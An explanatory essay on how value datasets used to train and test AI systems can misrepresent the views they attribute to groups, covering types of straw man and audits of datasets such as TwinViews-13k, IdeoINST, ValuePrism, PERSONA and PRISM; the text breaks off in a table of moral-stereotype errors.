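# Strawmanning in value datasets: testing whether written views represent the people who hold them

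## What it means to misrepresent a view in a dataset

A value dataset is a collection of written statements, questions or judgments on matters where people's values differ, such as abortion, immigration or what children owe their parents. Developers use these datasets to train and test AI systems. The person who wrote a statement often does not hold the view it expresses, and the people who do hold that view may never have seen the statement. This can lead to strawmanning, where a statement is used to represent a group's view but expresses it in a way the group would not.

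A dataset from IBM shows how written views can come from people who don't hold them. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, chose 71 controversial topics, such as "We should abolish capital punishment", and asked crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write one argument for and one against each topic they saw. A worker who wanted to abolish the death penalty therefore also had to argue for keeping it, in 35 to 210 characters. Ten raters per argument then said whether they would recommend that a friend use it as it stood in a speech on that side, "regardless of personal opinion". They did not judge whether a supporter of the death penalty would recognise the argument as their own view.

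This procedure was reasonable for IBM's purpose, which was to rank arguments by quality, but the sentences were later used for other purposes. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) took 7,368 of its 9,324 arguments from the IBM set, and three crowd workers labelled each argument for the values behind it. That collection was still in use in October 2026, as a source of questions for a new dataset on cultural values described in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026).

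A *holder* is a person who holds the view that a statement expresses. A *holder-written statement* is written by a holder, and an *outsider-written statement* is written by a person or model that does not hold the view.

### What value datasets are for

One use of value datasets is to train models. *Model vs. User* (2026), a paper on aligning models with values during conversation, cites several studies in which fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on value-labelled text moved models towards a target profile of values. The origin of the text affects the outcome. *PLURAL* (2026) presents a training set generated from people's survey answers and, for one country, India, compares it with an equal amount of data generated from invented personas. The survey-based data cut the model's mean absolute error by 18.1%, and the persona-based data cut it by 7%.

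Other datasets are used to test models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five political perspectives for each topic. One question describes young women as "brainwashed" into believing that children are a curse. This question can show how a model treats people who worry about falling birth rates only to the extent that some of them actually express the worry that way.

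Yao and colleagues sort evidence about values into four kinds, each with a limitation. Collections of several defensible views on a question often give little evidence of which communities hold them. Synthetic data, which a language model writes to fit a demographic profile or persona, shows how the model simulates people and may reproduce the model's stereotypes. Surveys record real people's answers, but mostly to general propositions, so they reveal little about how the same people weigh their values in a particular case. Ratings of chatbot answers come from real people in concrete situations, but a rater may prefer an answer because it is more fluent. Strawmanning is mainly a risk in collections of views and synthetic data, because someone who doesn't hold the view may have written the statement.

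### Pluralistic alignment and its three forms

Many of these datasets support *pluralistic alignment*, the effort to build AI systems that serve people with differing values. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) objected that the usual training on human preferences fits models to an average and treats disagreement as noise. They distinguished three forms that pluralism could take in a model. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

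An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers: expand access broadly, expand it with exemptions, or keep it as it is. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or a significant part of the population would agree. They warn that a poorly chosen range can produce false balance.

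A *steerably pluralistic* model adopts a given perspective on request. If a user asks it to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model should explain that priority and follow it coherently. The risk is flattening, which means treating the varied people under a broad label, such as a nationality, as if they all held the same view.

A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers over many samples should split in the same proportions. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and a reference group *g*, the model's probability P_M(y | x, g) should approximate the human frequency P_H(y | x, g).

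Wu and Bodhwani add that anyone making such a claim must specify whose views count. They imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% of people choosing option A in the first and 20% in the second. A model that swaps these figures still exactly matches the 50% who choose A in the whole population, but it assigns each group the other's opinions.

All of this depends on how the views are worded. A model meant to present a range of positions, or to represent one of them, needs text that states those positions as their holders would. Similarly, a distribution of answers is only as informative as the answer options.

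### Four kinds of misrepresentation

Philosophers of argument have named several ways to misrepresent a view. A *straw man*, in the textbook sense, is a distorted version of a view that is easier to reject than the view itself. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, identified another form. As Ribeiro (2008) summarises their distinction in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, a speaker can misrepresent the strength of an opponent's argument, or misrepresent the state of a whole debate by choosing a weak opponent to answer. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, call the second form a *weak man* and describe two further kinds, the *hollow man* and the *iron man*.

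IBM's topic of capital punishment can illustrate all four. Suppose a dataset needs one sentence for people who want to keep the death penalty, and most of them, when asked, would say something like "Some murders are so terrible that death is the only just punishment." (This sentence and the four below are inventions.)

A straw man would be "The state should execute everyone who kills another person." It extends the claim from some murders to every killing, so one case of manslaughter is enough to refute it. Aikin and Casey give a similar example, in which one speaker reports suggestions that a philosophers' association amend its system of job interviews, and the other rejects the idea of abandoning it.

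A weak man is a view that some people really hold, chosen because it is weaker than what most people on that side would say. One example is "We should keep the death penalty because an execution costs less than a life in prison." An opponent can answer that capital trials and appeals are expensive, but this doesn't address the reason most supporters give. In Aikin and Casey's example, a critic dismisses the local-food movement after refuting its claim about fuel savings, although its supporters also appeal to farming methods and local economies.

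A hollow man is a view attributed to one side of a debate although nobody identifiable holds it, such as "We should keep executions because the public enjoys them." Aikin and Casey treat the phrase "some say" as the usual sign, because it names nobody who could deny holding the view. A dataset column headed "opposing view" likewise doesn't identify who holds the views it lists.

An iron man is a version of a view improved beyond what its holders would say or accept, such as "A state may execute only where guilt is beyond all doubt, since retribution within strict limits honours the offender's moral agency." Few supporters of the death penalty talk like this, and some would reject the condition about doubt. Aikin and Casey describe a professor who turns a student's puzzlement about a thought experiment into a sophisticated critique that the student probably did not mean. That can be good teaching,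 but a dataset builder who overcorrects a straw man in this way misrepresents the people who hold the view.

Aikin and Casey argue that a straw man is a fallacy only when someone uses it to close a discussion too early or to make the other side look incompetent, so an author of logic exercises may invent silly arguments without wronging anyone. This condition is hard to apply to datasets, because a row has no speaker arguing for a conclusion. But a row can still misattribute a view. It assigns a sentence to a side, and a model that learns from it, or a researcher who scores answers against it, will inherit that assignment whatever the writer intended.

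The weak man is the hardest of the four to catch, since it can be, in Aikin and Casey's phrase, "scrupulously accurate". Suppose that the sentence about costs comes word for word from a letter that a supporter of the death penalty sent to a newspaper. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct. The sentence would be informative in a list of twenty reasons that supporters give, but if it is the only statement of the view in the dataset, readers may infer that it is the best or the usual reason supporters have. That inference is false even though the quotation is authentic. A dataset builder therefore cannot rule out weak men merely by collecting statements from people who hold the view.

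Aikin and Casey (2017) conclude in *Straw man* that the only way to detect a straw man is to know the correct representation. In a dataset, the correct representation depends on what each sentence is meant to represent.

### Three things a statement can represent

A statement may be meant to represent what a typical holder of a view says, the strongest case for the view, or one point in the range of views that holders have. Under the earlier assumptions about what death penalty supporters think, how well the five sentences represent their view depends on which of these meanings is used.

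| Sentence | Typical holder | Strongest case | One point in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some murders are so terrible that death is the only just punishment | Succeeds | Doubtful: it asserts more than it argues | Succeeds |
| The state should execute everyone who kills another person | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless some holders go that far |
| An execution costs less than a life in prison | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
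| The public enjoys executions | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Execution only where guilt is beyond all doubt, within strict limits | Fails | May succeed | Succeeds only if some holders accept it |

A dataset builder needs evidence of what most holders of a view say before claiming that a sentence is typical of them. Even then, holders will not all agree that the sentence represents their view. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,208 people in the United States to write down their own views, vote on one another's statements and rate how well eight models' answers represented them. The models often failed to satisfy the largest opinion groups, and the paper suggests one possible reason is that people who share a viewpoint do not always agree on whether a given text represents it.

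Identifying the strongest case for a view means judging the quality of arguments, and their popularity matters little. IBM's question about a friend's speech is closer to this kind of judgment, but it doesn't establish whether people who hold the view would accept the argument as a case for what they believe. If they wouldn't, the argument is an iron man rather than a strong statement of their view.

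A single point in the range has an easier standard to meet, because only some holders need to recognise it as theirs. The collection as a whole must then represent the range. Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures. *Coverage* is the share of the views people really hold that appears in a set, and *validity* is the share of the views in the set that people really hold. On whether to tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six distinct viewpoints, while a for-and-against format would allow only two. A dataset with one faithful statement each for two of the six would have a validity of 1 and a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. Adding a hollow man would lower validity to 2/3 and leave coverage unchanged. Counting people instead of viewpoints would give a different result. If the two statements were the call for stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and a mixed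 position (about 5%), they would represent roughly two-thirds of the sample.

A dataset builder therefore has to say which target each statement is meant to represent. The sentence about costs is accurate when labeled "a reason some supporters give", but it becomes a weak man when labeled "the case for the death penalty". The label matters more when other people reuse the statements. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept only the IBM arguments that at least half of the raters had judged to be of high quality, which was sensible for a study of the values behind arguments. Anyone who later reads those arguments as typical opinion has changed the target, and nothing in their wording shows that they were selected for quality.

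### Mill's case for hearing holders

The best-known argument for taking a view from its holders is John Stuart Mill's. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people who cannot refute the opposing reasons, or do not even know them, have no ground for preferring their own opinion. He said they must know those reasons in their most persuasive form and hear them "from persons who actually believe them; who defend them in earnest", not only from their own teachers with refutations attached. A crowd worker who writes both sides of a topic is in much the same position as those teachers.

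This is a good reason to seek out people who hold a view, but it settles less about written data than it might seem to, because Mill wanted the strongest case for the view. He thought that once a creed is secure, its followers inherit it and remember little more than a few phrases learned by rote. Such followers would write the strongest case poorly, but their stock phrases would be the right material for a dataset of typical opinion.

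Mill also had a live exchange in mind. He asked how anyone can know that an objection has been answered satisfactorily if the objectors have no chance to show that it hasn't. A sentence in a dataset gives them no such chance, whoever wrote it. On this point, his argument supports asking people who hold a view to check statements of it at least as much as it supports asking them to write the statements.

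Mill thought outsiders could state a view they didn't hold fairly. He praised Cicero for studying an adversary's case at least as intensely as his own, and where an important truth has no opponents, he thought it "indispensable to imagine them" and to give them the best arguments a skilled devil's advocate could find. He offered no evidence about how often ordinary people manage this. An ideological Turing test can test whether crowd workers, researchers or language models do, by checking whether people who hold a view accept an outsider's statement of it as readily as one written by someone who shares it.

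## Finding out who wrote the statements and what was checked

An audit of a value dataset can begin with the paper that introduced it. Before recruiting any raters, an auditor can look there for the answers to four questions:

- Who wrote each statement, and did the writer hold the view?
- What instruction did the writer follow?
- Who checked the statements?
- What exactly did the checkers have to decide?

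The instruction matters because the people who produce the data often do not choose its goals. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that project managers and clients with authority over data workers often decide which values take priority.

The exact wording of the checkers' task matters because a paper's abstract tends to reduce it to a word such as "quality" or "verified", and the checkers may have decided something quite different from what a reader would assume. The full wording is often in an appendix.

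### TwinViews-13k, from prompt to audit

TwinViews-13k is a set of 13,855 pairs of short political statements, each pair containing a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) created it for *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* to test whether reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, favour one political side. They knew of few large collections of statements matched by topic, so they generated one and released it for other researchers.

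GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the statements. Fulay and colleagues ran one prompt repeatedly, each time requesting 50 pairs of statements "that are left-leaning and right-leaning in nature", with a topic for each pair. The rest of the prompt covers only the file format. There is no mention of conservatives, liberals or voters, and no request for the reasons that people on either side give. The paper's main text reports an instruction to keep the two statements in a pair as similar as possible in style and length, but the prompt printed in the appendix does not include it. An auditor should go by the printed prompt, or ask the researchers which version they ran.

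The sample pairs in the paper vary in how evenly they treat the two sides. On clean energy, both statements give reasons. One says investment will create jobs and a more sustainable future, and the other says subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. On public transport, the left-leaning statement calls for affordable access to reduce congestion and pollution, while the right-leaning one says, without giving a reason, that investment should be minimal and people should rely on private vehicles. Some people on the right may hold that view, and polls could show how many, but the prompt did not require GPT-3.5 to check.

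The audit had two parts. First, two of the authors read random samples of pairs, looking for statements that took no political position or took one inappropriate for their side. They found none. Then two language models sorted the statements. Gemma-2B-instruct, a small Google model, sorted all of them, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct sorted a random sample of 300 pairs. Each model had to answer in one word whether a statement was "more ideologically liberal or conservative", and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each word. These were Gemma's results:

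| Statements | Mean probability of "liberal" | Mean probability of "conservative" | Median probability of the intended word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.814 | 0.116 | 0.873 |
| Right-leaning | 0.298 | 0.645 | 0.768 |

OpenAI's interface returned probabilities only for the most likely words. For GPT-3.5, these included the intended word for 295 of the 300 left-leaning statements and 292 of the right-leaning ones. They included the opposite word for only four left-leaning and six right-leaning statements.

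Fulay and colleagues state that their research involved no human subjects, so they did not ask a sample of conservatives or liberals whether the statements expressed their views. The two authors who read the samples may hold some of the views, but they were looking for misplaced statements. GPT-3.5's agreement with the labels is also weak evidence, because a closely related model wrote the statements. If both models associate the same clichés with conservatives, GPT-3.5 will agree with the labels whether or not conservatives talk that way.

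### Why a recognisable statement can be a caricature

The scores show that readers can usually tell which side a statement is meant to represent, but not that people on that side would endorse it. Wording that makes the side easier to recognize can also make those people less likely to endorse the statement.

In an invented example, a population has equal numbers of conservatives and liberals. One statement is acceptable to 90% of conservatives and 60% of liberals, and another to 20% of conservatives and 1% of liberals. A person who accepts the first statement is a conservative with probability 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 0.60. For the second, the probability is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) = 0.95. Someone guessing which side a statement represents will therefore be far more confident about the second, although 80% of conservatives reject it.

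A sorting check estimates P(conservative | statement), the probability that a statement comes from a conservative. Endorsement by holders is P(accepts | conservative), the probability that a conservative accepts the statement. A claim that only one side would make raises the first probability. A concession to the other side, or an appeal to a value that both sides share, tends to lower that probability, even when most holders would put their view that way. Gemma's answers draw on its training text rather than a calculation from surveys, but for a similar reason its confidence should be highest for statements with strongly partisan wording.

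Fulay and colleagues looked at the TwinViews statements with the lowest probability of belonging to their intended side. Only a few were clearly out of place. More often, a statement expressed an opinion that suited its intended side, but in the other side's style. One right-leaning statement was that "parents should have the freedom to choose early childhood education options" that match their values and preferences. The researchers recognised this as the conservative belief in school choice, expressed in language more typical of the left.

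That statement may be one of the better ones in the dataset. A conservative parent could say it, and its low score may only mean that many liberals could say it too. A harsher statement about state schools would probably have scored higher. The published averages cover all 13,855 pairs, so Fulay and colleagues did not delete low-scoring statements, and this check did not make TwinViews more extreme. But a dataset builder who keeps only the statements that a classifier scores highly, or has a model rewrite the others until they score highly, will select for caricature.

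A high score on this check doesn't distinguish a faithful statement from a straw man, because both can be easy to recognise. "Abortion should be illegal", for example, is easy to recognise and faithful to the views of many opponents of abortion. The check can still catch swapped labels and statements with no political content, and it can confirm that the two sides' statements differ, which an experiment comparing them needs.

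The gap between 0.814 and 0.645 is equally hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 may have written the right-leaning statements in milder or more left-sounding language, or Gemma may be more likely to answer "liberal" whatever it reads. Neither explanation shows whether people on the left or the right would be happier with the statements written to represent them. Fulay and colleagues warn that the prompt and the model may have introduced biases, and that they cannot rule out a systematic bias in style.

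### Datasets written to show a leaning

Recognisability was the standard for checking the statements in TwinViews, and in IdeoINST it was also part of the writing instruction. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) built IdeoINST for *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, a study of how easily fine-tuning can change a model's politics. The dataset has about 6,000 questions and requests on six topics, including immigration, race, and crime and guns. GPT-4 wrote them from Pew Research Center survey questions, then wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning response to each.

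GPT-4 was prompted to convey the principles "typically associated with" the left or right in under 100 words, without naming the leaning, and to make sure that "the evaluator infers" the intended stance. It therefore had to make the side easy to guess, which a conservative explaining a view on immigration would have no need to do.

For the check, one volunteer, a US citizen who knew American politics well, labelled 180 of the responses, 30 per topic, as left, neutral or right. The labels closely matched the intended sides, with F1 scores of 0.91 for the left and 0.92 for the right. An F1 score combines the share of a side's responses that are correctly identified with the share of labels for that side that are correct. Chen and colleagues counted the 24 responses labelled neutral as mismatches, although some may have been moderate statements that many people who hold the view would accept.

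They also explain why they used GPT-4 to classify other models' answers. They argue that identifying ideology in a text often takes specialist knowledge, so ordinary crowd workers cannot do it accurately, and experts cost too much. That argument is reasonable for classification, but people need much less expertise to say whether they agree with a statement. Conservatives can say whether a sentence expresses what they think without having a theory of conservatism, but the study did not ask them.

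Researchers who reuse a dataset may repeat its reputation without the details of how it was checked. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes IdeoINST as "high-quality" and uses it to train left-leaning and right-leaning versions of several models. In the paper that introduced IdeoINST, the only human check of the responses themselves was one volunteer sorting 180 of them by political leaning. This supports using the dataset to push a model in a recognisable direction, but it does not show that the resulting model speaks as people on the left or right do.

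An earlier and larger project, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), used models to write 154 datasets testing many kinds of behaviour. Some consist of statements that a person with a given outlook, such as a political conservative, would supposedly agree or disagree with. Crowd workers rated the examples as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, which is good evidence that the labels make sense to readers. But the check did not test whether people who hold these outlooks endorse the statements, because workers of any politics can agree that a statement sounds like something a conservative would accept without accepting it themselves.

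### How the question changed the result for ValuePrism

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes ValuePrism, a dataset built from 31,000 situations that people had typed into an online demonstration, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties relevant to each situation, explained their relevance, and labelled each as supporting or opposing the action. This produced 218,000 entries and cost about $1,044. Researchers asked people two different questions about this kind of material.

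In the first check, three crowd workers judged the relevance and quality of each entry in a tenth of the dataset. All three rated the entry as good in 91% of cases. Workers could also suggest anything missing, but they did so only 0.35% of the time.

For the second check, the researchers recruited about 600 people from varied backgrounds and tried to include marginalised groups. These people said whether they themselves agreed with each of 683 entries, and whether they had a perspective that was missing. On average, they agreed 81% of the time and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time.

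The difference in approval is larger than it looks. If all three workers approved 91% of the entries, then between 91% and 97% of individual votes were favourable, depending on how many workers objected to the rest. For personal agreement, the figure is 81%. Sorensen and colleagues offer the sensible explanation that a person can consider an entry reasonable "according to someone" without agreeing with it.

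The two groups were asked different questions, but they also came from different recruitment platforms. The figures for missing perspectives are especially hard to compare because many people in the second group wrote only "Yes" or gave an answer that did not fit the categories of values, rights and duties. The 30% therefore does not mean that GPT-4 omitted a distinct value in nearly a third of cases.

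The second check came closer to asking holders, but it did not separate how common a view is from how accurately it is worded, which an audit needs to do. When the situation was tipping a landlord, only 8% agreed that tenants might owe their landlord gratitude. Perhaps few people feel such a duty, or perhaps those who do would describe it differently. To tell which, a researcher would have to find people who hold the value and then ask them about the wording. A faithful statement of a rare view should get low agreement from the public and high agreement from its holders.

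Another entry is about Somali pirates who ransom a ship to feed their families. GPT-4 wrote that the pirates perceive their gain as a just cause, and 24% of the annotators agreed. The annotators' agreement is not evidence that pirates hold this belief.

### When the checkers imitate someone else

*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) replaces the people whose preferences matter with synthetic respondents, which are language models told to answer as a person of a given description. The researchers created 1,586 descriptions from US census records and added details such as personality, political views and hobbies. One describes a retired Filipino American woman of 73 who is a liberal Democrat and likes gardening. Another describes a ten-year-old girl who is "too young to have political views". They used a simulation because it can be rerun each time someone wants to test a new model,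 whereas the same group of real people cannot be called back each time.

GPT-4 did almost all of the work on the preferences. It answered a question without seeing the persona's description, then rewrote the answer to suit the persona. The researchers assumed that the persona would prefer the rewritten answer. A model playing the persona chose the rewritten answer over the original 96% of the time. This mainly shows that GPT-4 represented the persona consistently when writing and judging answers.

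The human check used 80 crowd workers, four for each of 20 personas. Each worker read a description of the persona and chose the answers they thought that person would prefer. The instructions said that the person "may or may not actually exist" and told workers not to answer from their own preferences.

Castricato and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). For example, with two options and chance agreement of 50%, observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.7. The values for GPT-4 and the human workers were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, which researchers usually call substantial agreement.

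The abstract describes this as verification "through human judges", but both the judges and the model were imitating the same persona. Their agreement could reflect an accurate picture of that persona or a shared stereotype of, say, a retired Filipino American Democrat. Castricato and colleagues could have helped to distinguish these explanations by asking retired Filipino American Democrats for their own preferences, but they didn't ask any. They acknowledge that the simulated feedback may not match real human preferences.

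### Starting from people's own words

Some researchers collect what people have already said instead of inventing views. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) criticised partisan question-and-answer sets written entirely by models for lacking diverse viewpoints. They started instead with 250,760 statements by 447 American politicians, taken from a website that compiles politicians' positions from speeches, press releases and other sources. They placed each politician in one of five groups, from the progressive left to the conservative right, based on the bills he or she had sponsored or co-sponsored.

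This gives each view an identifiable source, but GPT-4o then rewrote the material. Many statements were neutral in tone and did not express a personal opinion, so the model put them in the first person and added words such as "support" or "oppose". "Abolish the death penalty" became "I believe the death penalty should be abolished." That change seems harmless, but rewriting a statement that really was neutral could attribute a stance to someone who had not taken one.

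The researchers checked the politicians' placement against existing labels. They also used a language model to measure whether statements from distant groups contradicted each other more than statements from neighbouring ones. Both checks tested how the views were arranged, and neither involved showing a rewritten statement to the politician or to voters with similar views.

Sources also varied within the dataset. For a separate task, the researchers took the left and right sentences from the Democratic and Republican manifestos but had GPT-4o write the centrist ones. A user who knew only that the dataset drew on real political texts could easily miss that the centrist examples in this task did not come from centrists.

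PRISM goes further by having participants speak only for themselves, without having to argue for a position they reject or guess what another person would prefer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) presents data from 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers from 75 countries and links each person's ratings to a detailed profile. Participants described their own values and wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI systems to behave. They then started conversations with language models on topics of their choice and rated the answers. PERSONA took its questions from these conversations but replaced the participants' judgments with those of synthetic respondents.

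*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recruited 530 of the original participants again about two years later and showed them what they had written about AI behaviour. Of these, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited the text, mostly making small changes. This is the clearest case among these datasets of people judging a written account of their own preferences. However, those preferences concern AI behaviour, and about two-thirds of the original participants did not take part. People may also be inclined to stand by something they know they wrote.

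The same study directly compared real people with synthetic respondents. The participants talked to four language models and ranked them. GPT-4o did the same after reading each person's demographic details, self-described values and written preferences. Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how closely two rankings matched. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 when one ranking reverses the other.

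GPT-4o's average score was 0.22 when it ranked the models after reading the participant's actual conversations, and 0.11 when it held its own conversations. The participants' rankings matched their own separate numerical ratings with a score of 0.57. GPT-4o still closely reproduced the overall popularity of the four models across all participants, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99.

These scores cannot be compared directly with PERSONA's kappa values because the tasks, models and measures differ. But they show why agreement between imitators is not enough. GPT-4o predicted individual preferences poorly even though it had each person's own words, and the researchers could see this only because they had the real person's answers.

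PRISM has limits as a source of statements about contested values. Its participants are disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking. It also contains no ready-made statements of "the conservative view" or "the liberal view" on a topic. Someone who labels a participant's sentence as one of these views is making a new claim about a group, and the fact that a participant wrote the sentence does not support that claim.

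The table below puts the audit questions to each dataset. ValuePrism has two rows because its checks asked different things.

| Dataset | Author of the wording | Checker | Question the checker answered | Did holders judge the wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinViews-13k | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Two of the researchers; two language models | Does the position suit its side? Is it liberal or conservative? | No |
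| IdeoINST | GPT-4 | One US volunteer | Is the response left, neutral or right? | No |
| Perez and colleagues' evaluations | Language models | Crowd workers | Is the example relevant, and is its label correct? | Not as holders |
| ValuePrism, first check | GPT-4 | Three crowd workers per entry | Is the entry relevant and good? Is anything missing? | No |
| ValuePrism, second check | GPT-4 | About 600 people from varied backgrounds | Do you agree? Is your perspective missing? | Partly: the sample mixed holders with others |
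| PERSONA | GPT-4 | A language model; 80 crowd workers | Which answer would this persona prefer? | No |
| Paschalides and colleagues' political answers | Politicians, rewritten by GPT-4o | Comparison with existing labels; a language model | Is the politician in the right group? Do distant groups contradict each other? | No |
| PRISM | The participants | 530 of the participants, two years later | Does your statement about AI behaviour still reflect your preferences? | Yes, their own |

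## Errors to expect when people write views they reject

Psychologists and political scientists have studied how people describe their opponents since at least the Vietnam War, mostly in the United States. Most of their studies ask people to estimate what opponents think. Two experiments are closer to a dataset writer's task because participants had to put the other side's view into words. Their results conflict on whether people make an opposing view sound too extreme.

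### Hawks and doves

Dawes, Singer and Lemons (1972) asked students who were "hawks" or "doves" on the Vietnam War to write statements that the typical hawk on campus would endorse, and others that the typical dove would endorse. Other hawks then agreed or disagreed with the hawk statements, and other doves did the same with the dove statements. When they rejected a statement, it was usually because it was too extreme. This account comes from a later summary by the psychologist Clark McCauley, quoted on the economics website Econlib (2013).

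| Readers | Writers | Statements rejected as too extreme | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | Doves | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Hawks | Hawks | 11 of 40 | 27.5% |
| Doves | Hawks | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Doves | Doves | 8 of 40 | 20% |

Hawks rejected 40% of the statements that doves wrote to represent hawkish views (top row), but they also rejected 27.5% of those written by other hawks. The ratings that holders of a view give to statements written by other holders are the *baseline*, and only rejections in excess of it are evidence that outsiders caricatured the view. Here the excess is 12.5 percentage points, or five statements in 40. When doves rated the statements that hawks wrote to represent dovish views, the excess was one statement.

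These samples are small. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rejection rates and each rests on *n* statements, the standard error of the difference is √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]. For the hawks, the standard error is 0.105, and the 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from about −8 to +33 points. For the doves, the interval runs from about −15 to +20. Both intervals include zero, but they also include errors large enough to ruin a dataset. Combining the two groups gives an excess of 7.5 points, with an interval from −6 to +21.

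McCauley concluded that doves significantly exaggerated the extremity of the typical hawk, while hawks showed only a weak tendency to exaggerate that of the typical dove. The counts alone don't support that contrast, because the two excesses differ by 10 points with an interval from −17 to +37. Dawes and colleagues may have had stronger evidence in the individual readers' ratings, which contain more information than a count of rejected statements. But if each student wrote several of the statements, the interval is too narrow. A new study would need about 220 statements from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting an excess as large as the hawks'.

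Dawes and colleagues considered two reasons why people might exaggerate an opposing position. People may disregard signs of moderation because these are harder to take in, or they may overstate the position because this weakens its arguments. A researcher with no wish to weaken anyone's case could still overlook moderation, so good intentions would remove only the second cause.

### Imitations that were too mild

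In *The straw man effect* (2022), Yeomans asked partisans on both sides of the American health care debate to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the 2010 health insurance law. The task was a game with rewards, and Yeomans used language-processing algorithms to compare participants' imitations of their opponents' arguments with genuine ones. Participants had a limited ability to reproduce their opponents' perspective and to tell genuine arguments from imitations, but the imitations were generally less extreme than the genuine arguments.

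Two differences between the experiments could explain this. First, the students in 1972 wrote opinions for a typical person to endorse, while Yeomans's participants listed arguments. A writer can easily overstate an opinion by asking for more bombing or an immediate surrender, but an argument the writer finds unconvincing may be vague and half-hearted. Second, hawks and doves compared the statements with their own opinions, whereas Yeomans compared texts with other texts. Real opponents of a law may write about it more heatedly than they would want the typical opponent's view to be stated.

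Both results could occur even if people always imitated their opponents in the same way. Suppose writers know which side an opponent is on but not how strongly that side feels, so they always aim for 7 on a scale of extremity from 0 to 10 (the numbers here are invented). Their imitations will be one point too extreme on an issue where the real holders average 6, and one point too mild where the holders average 8. The direction of the error depends on where the holders stand, which the writers don't know.

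An auditor therefore cannot assume that errors make views more extreme. Asking only "Is this statement too extreme?" will miss statements that are too weak, so people who hold the view need a way to report those too. Relying on an average is also risky, because a dataset in which half the statements are too harsh and half are too mild could look accurate.

Statements that are too mild are easy to miss because they look fair. Here are two invented objections to ObamaCare: "Some people have concerns about the cost of the law" and "The government has no right to fine me for refusing to buy something I don't want." An outsider might well write the first, and a reviewer checking for offensive caricatures would pass it. But it leaves out the objection of people who oppose being forced to buy insurance.

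Yeomans also found that politically sophisticated people gave better accounts of their own side but not of their opponents'. If this holds for dataset writers, hiring well-informed people will not improve their statements of views they reject, and may create a new imbalance. A team of well-informed liberals could write excellent liberal statements and mediocre conservative ones. Comparing a model's reactions to the two sets would then partly measure the difference in quality.

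### Values that opponents leave out

Besides making a view too extreme, a writer may misjudge which values lie behind it. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, studied this by giving 2,212 American visitors to a psychology research website a questionnaire about five kinds of moral concern: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Each participant completed four of the questionnaire's six versions, answering as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative, depending on the version.

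Participants correctly judged that liberals put more weight on harm and fairness than conservatives do, and less on loyalty, authority and purity. But they greatly exaggerated the gaps. Across the questionnaire's scales, the real difference between liberals and conservatives averaged 0.57 points, while the imagined difference between typical members of the two groups averaged 1.41. Even people who called themselves strongly liberal and strongly conservative differed by only 0.98 on average.

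The table gives the average errors in standard deviations. A negative number means that the people guessing underestimated how much the group cared.

| People guessing | Conservatives' concern for harm and fairness | Conservatives' concern for loyalty, authority and purity | Liberals' concern for harm and fairness | Liberals' concern for loyalty, authority and purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −0.98 | +0.55 | +0.40 | −0.62 |
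| Moderates | −0.48 | +0.28 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Conservatives | −0.34 | +0.34 | −0.08 | −0.46 |

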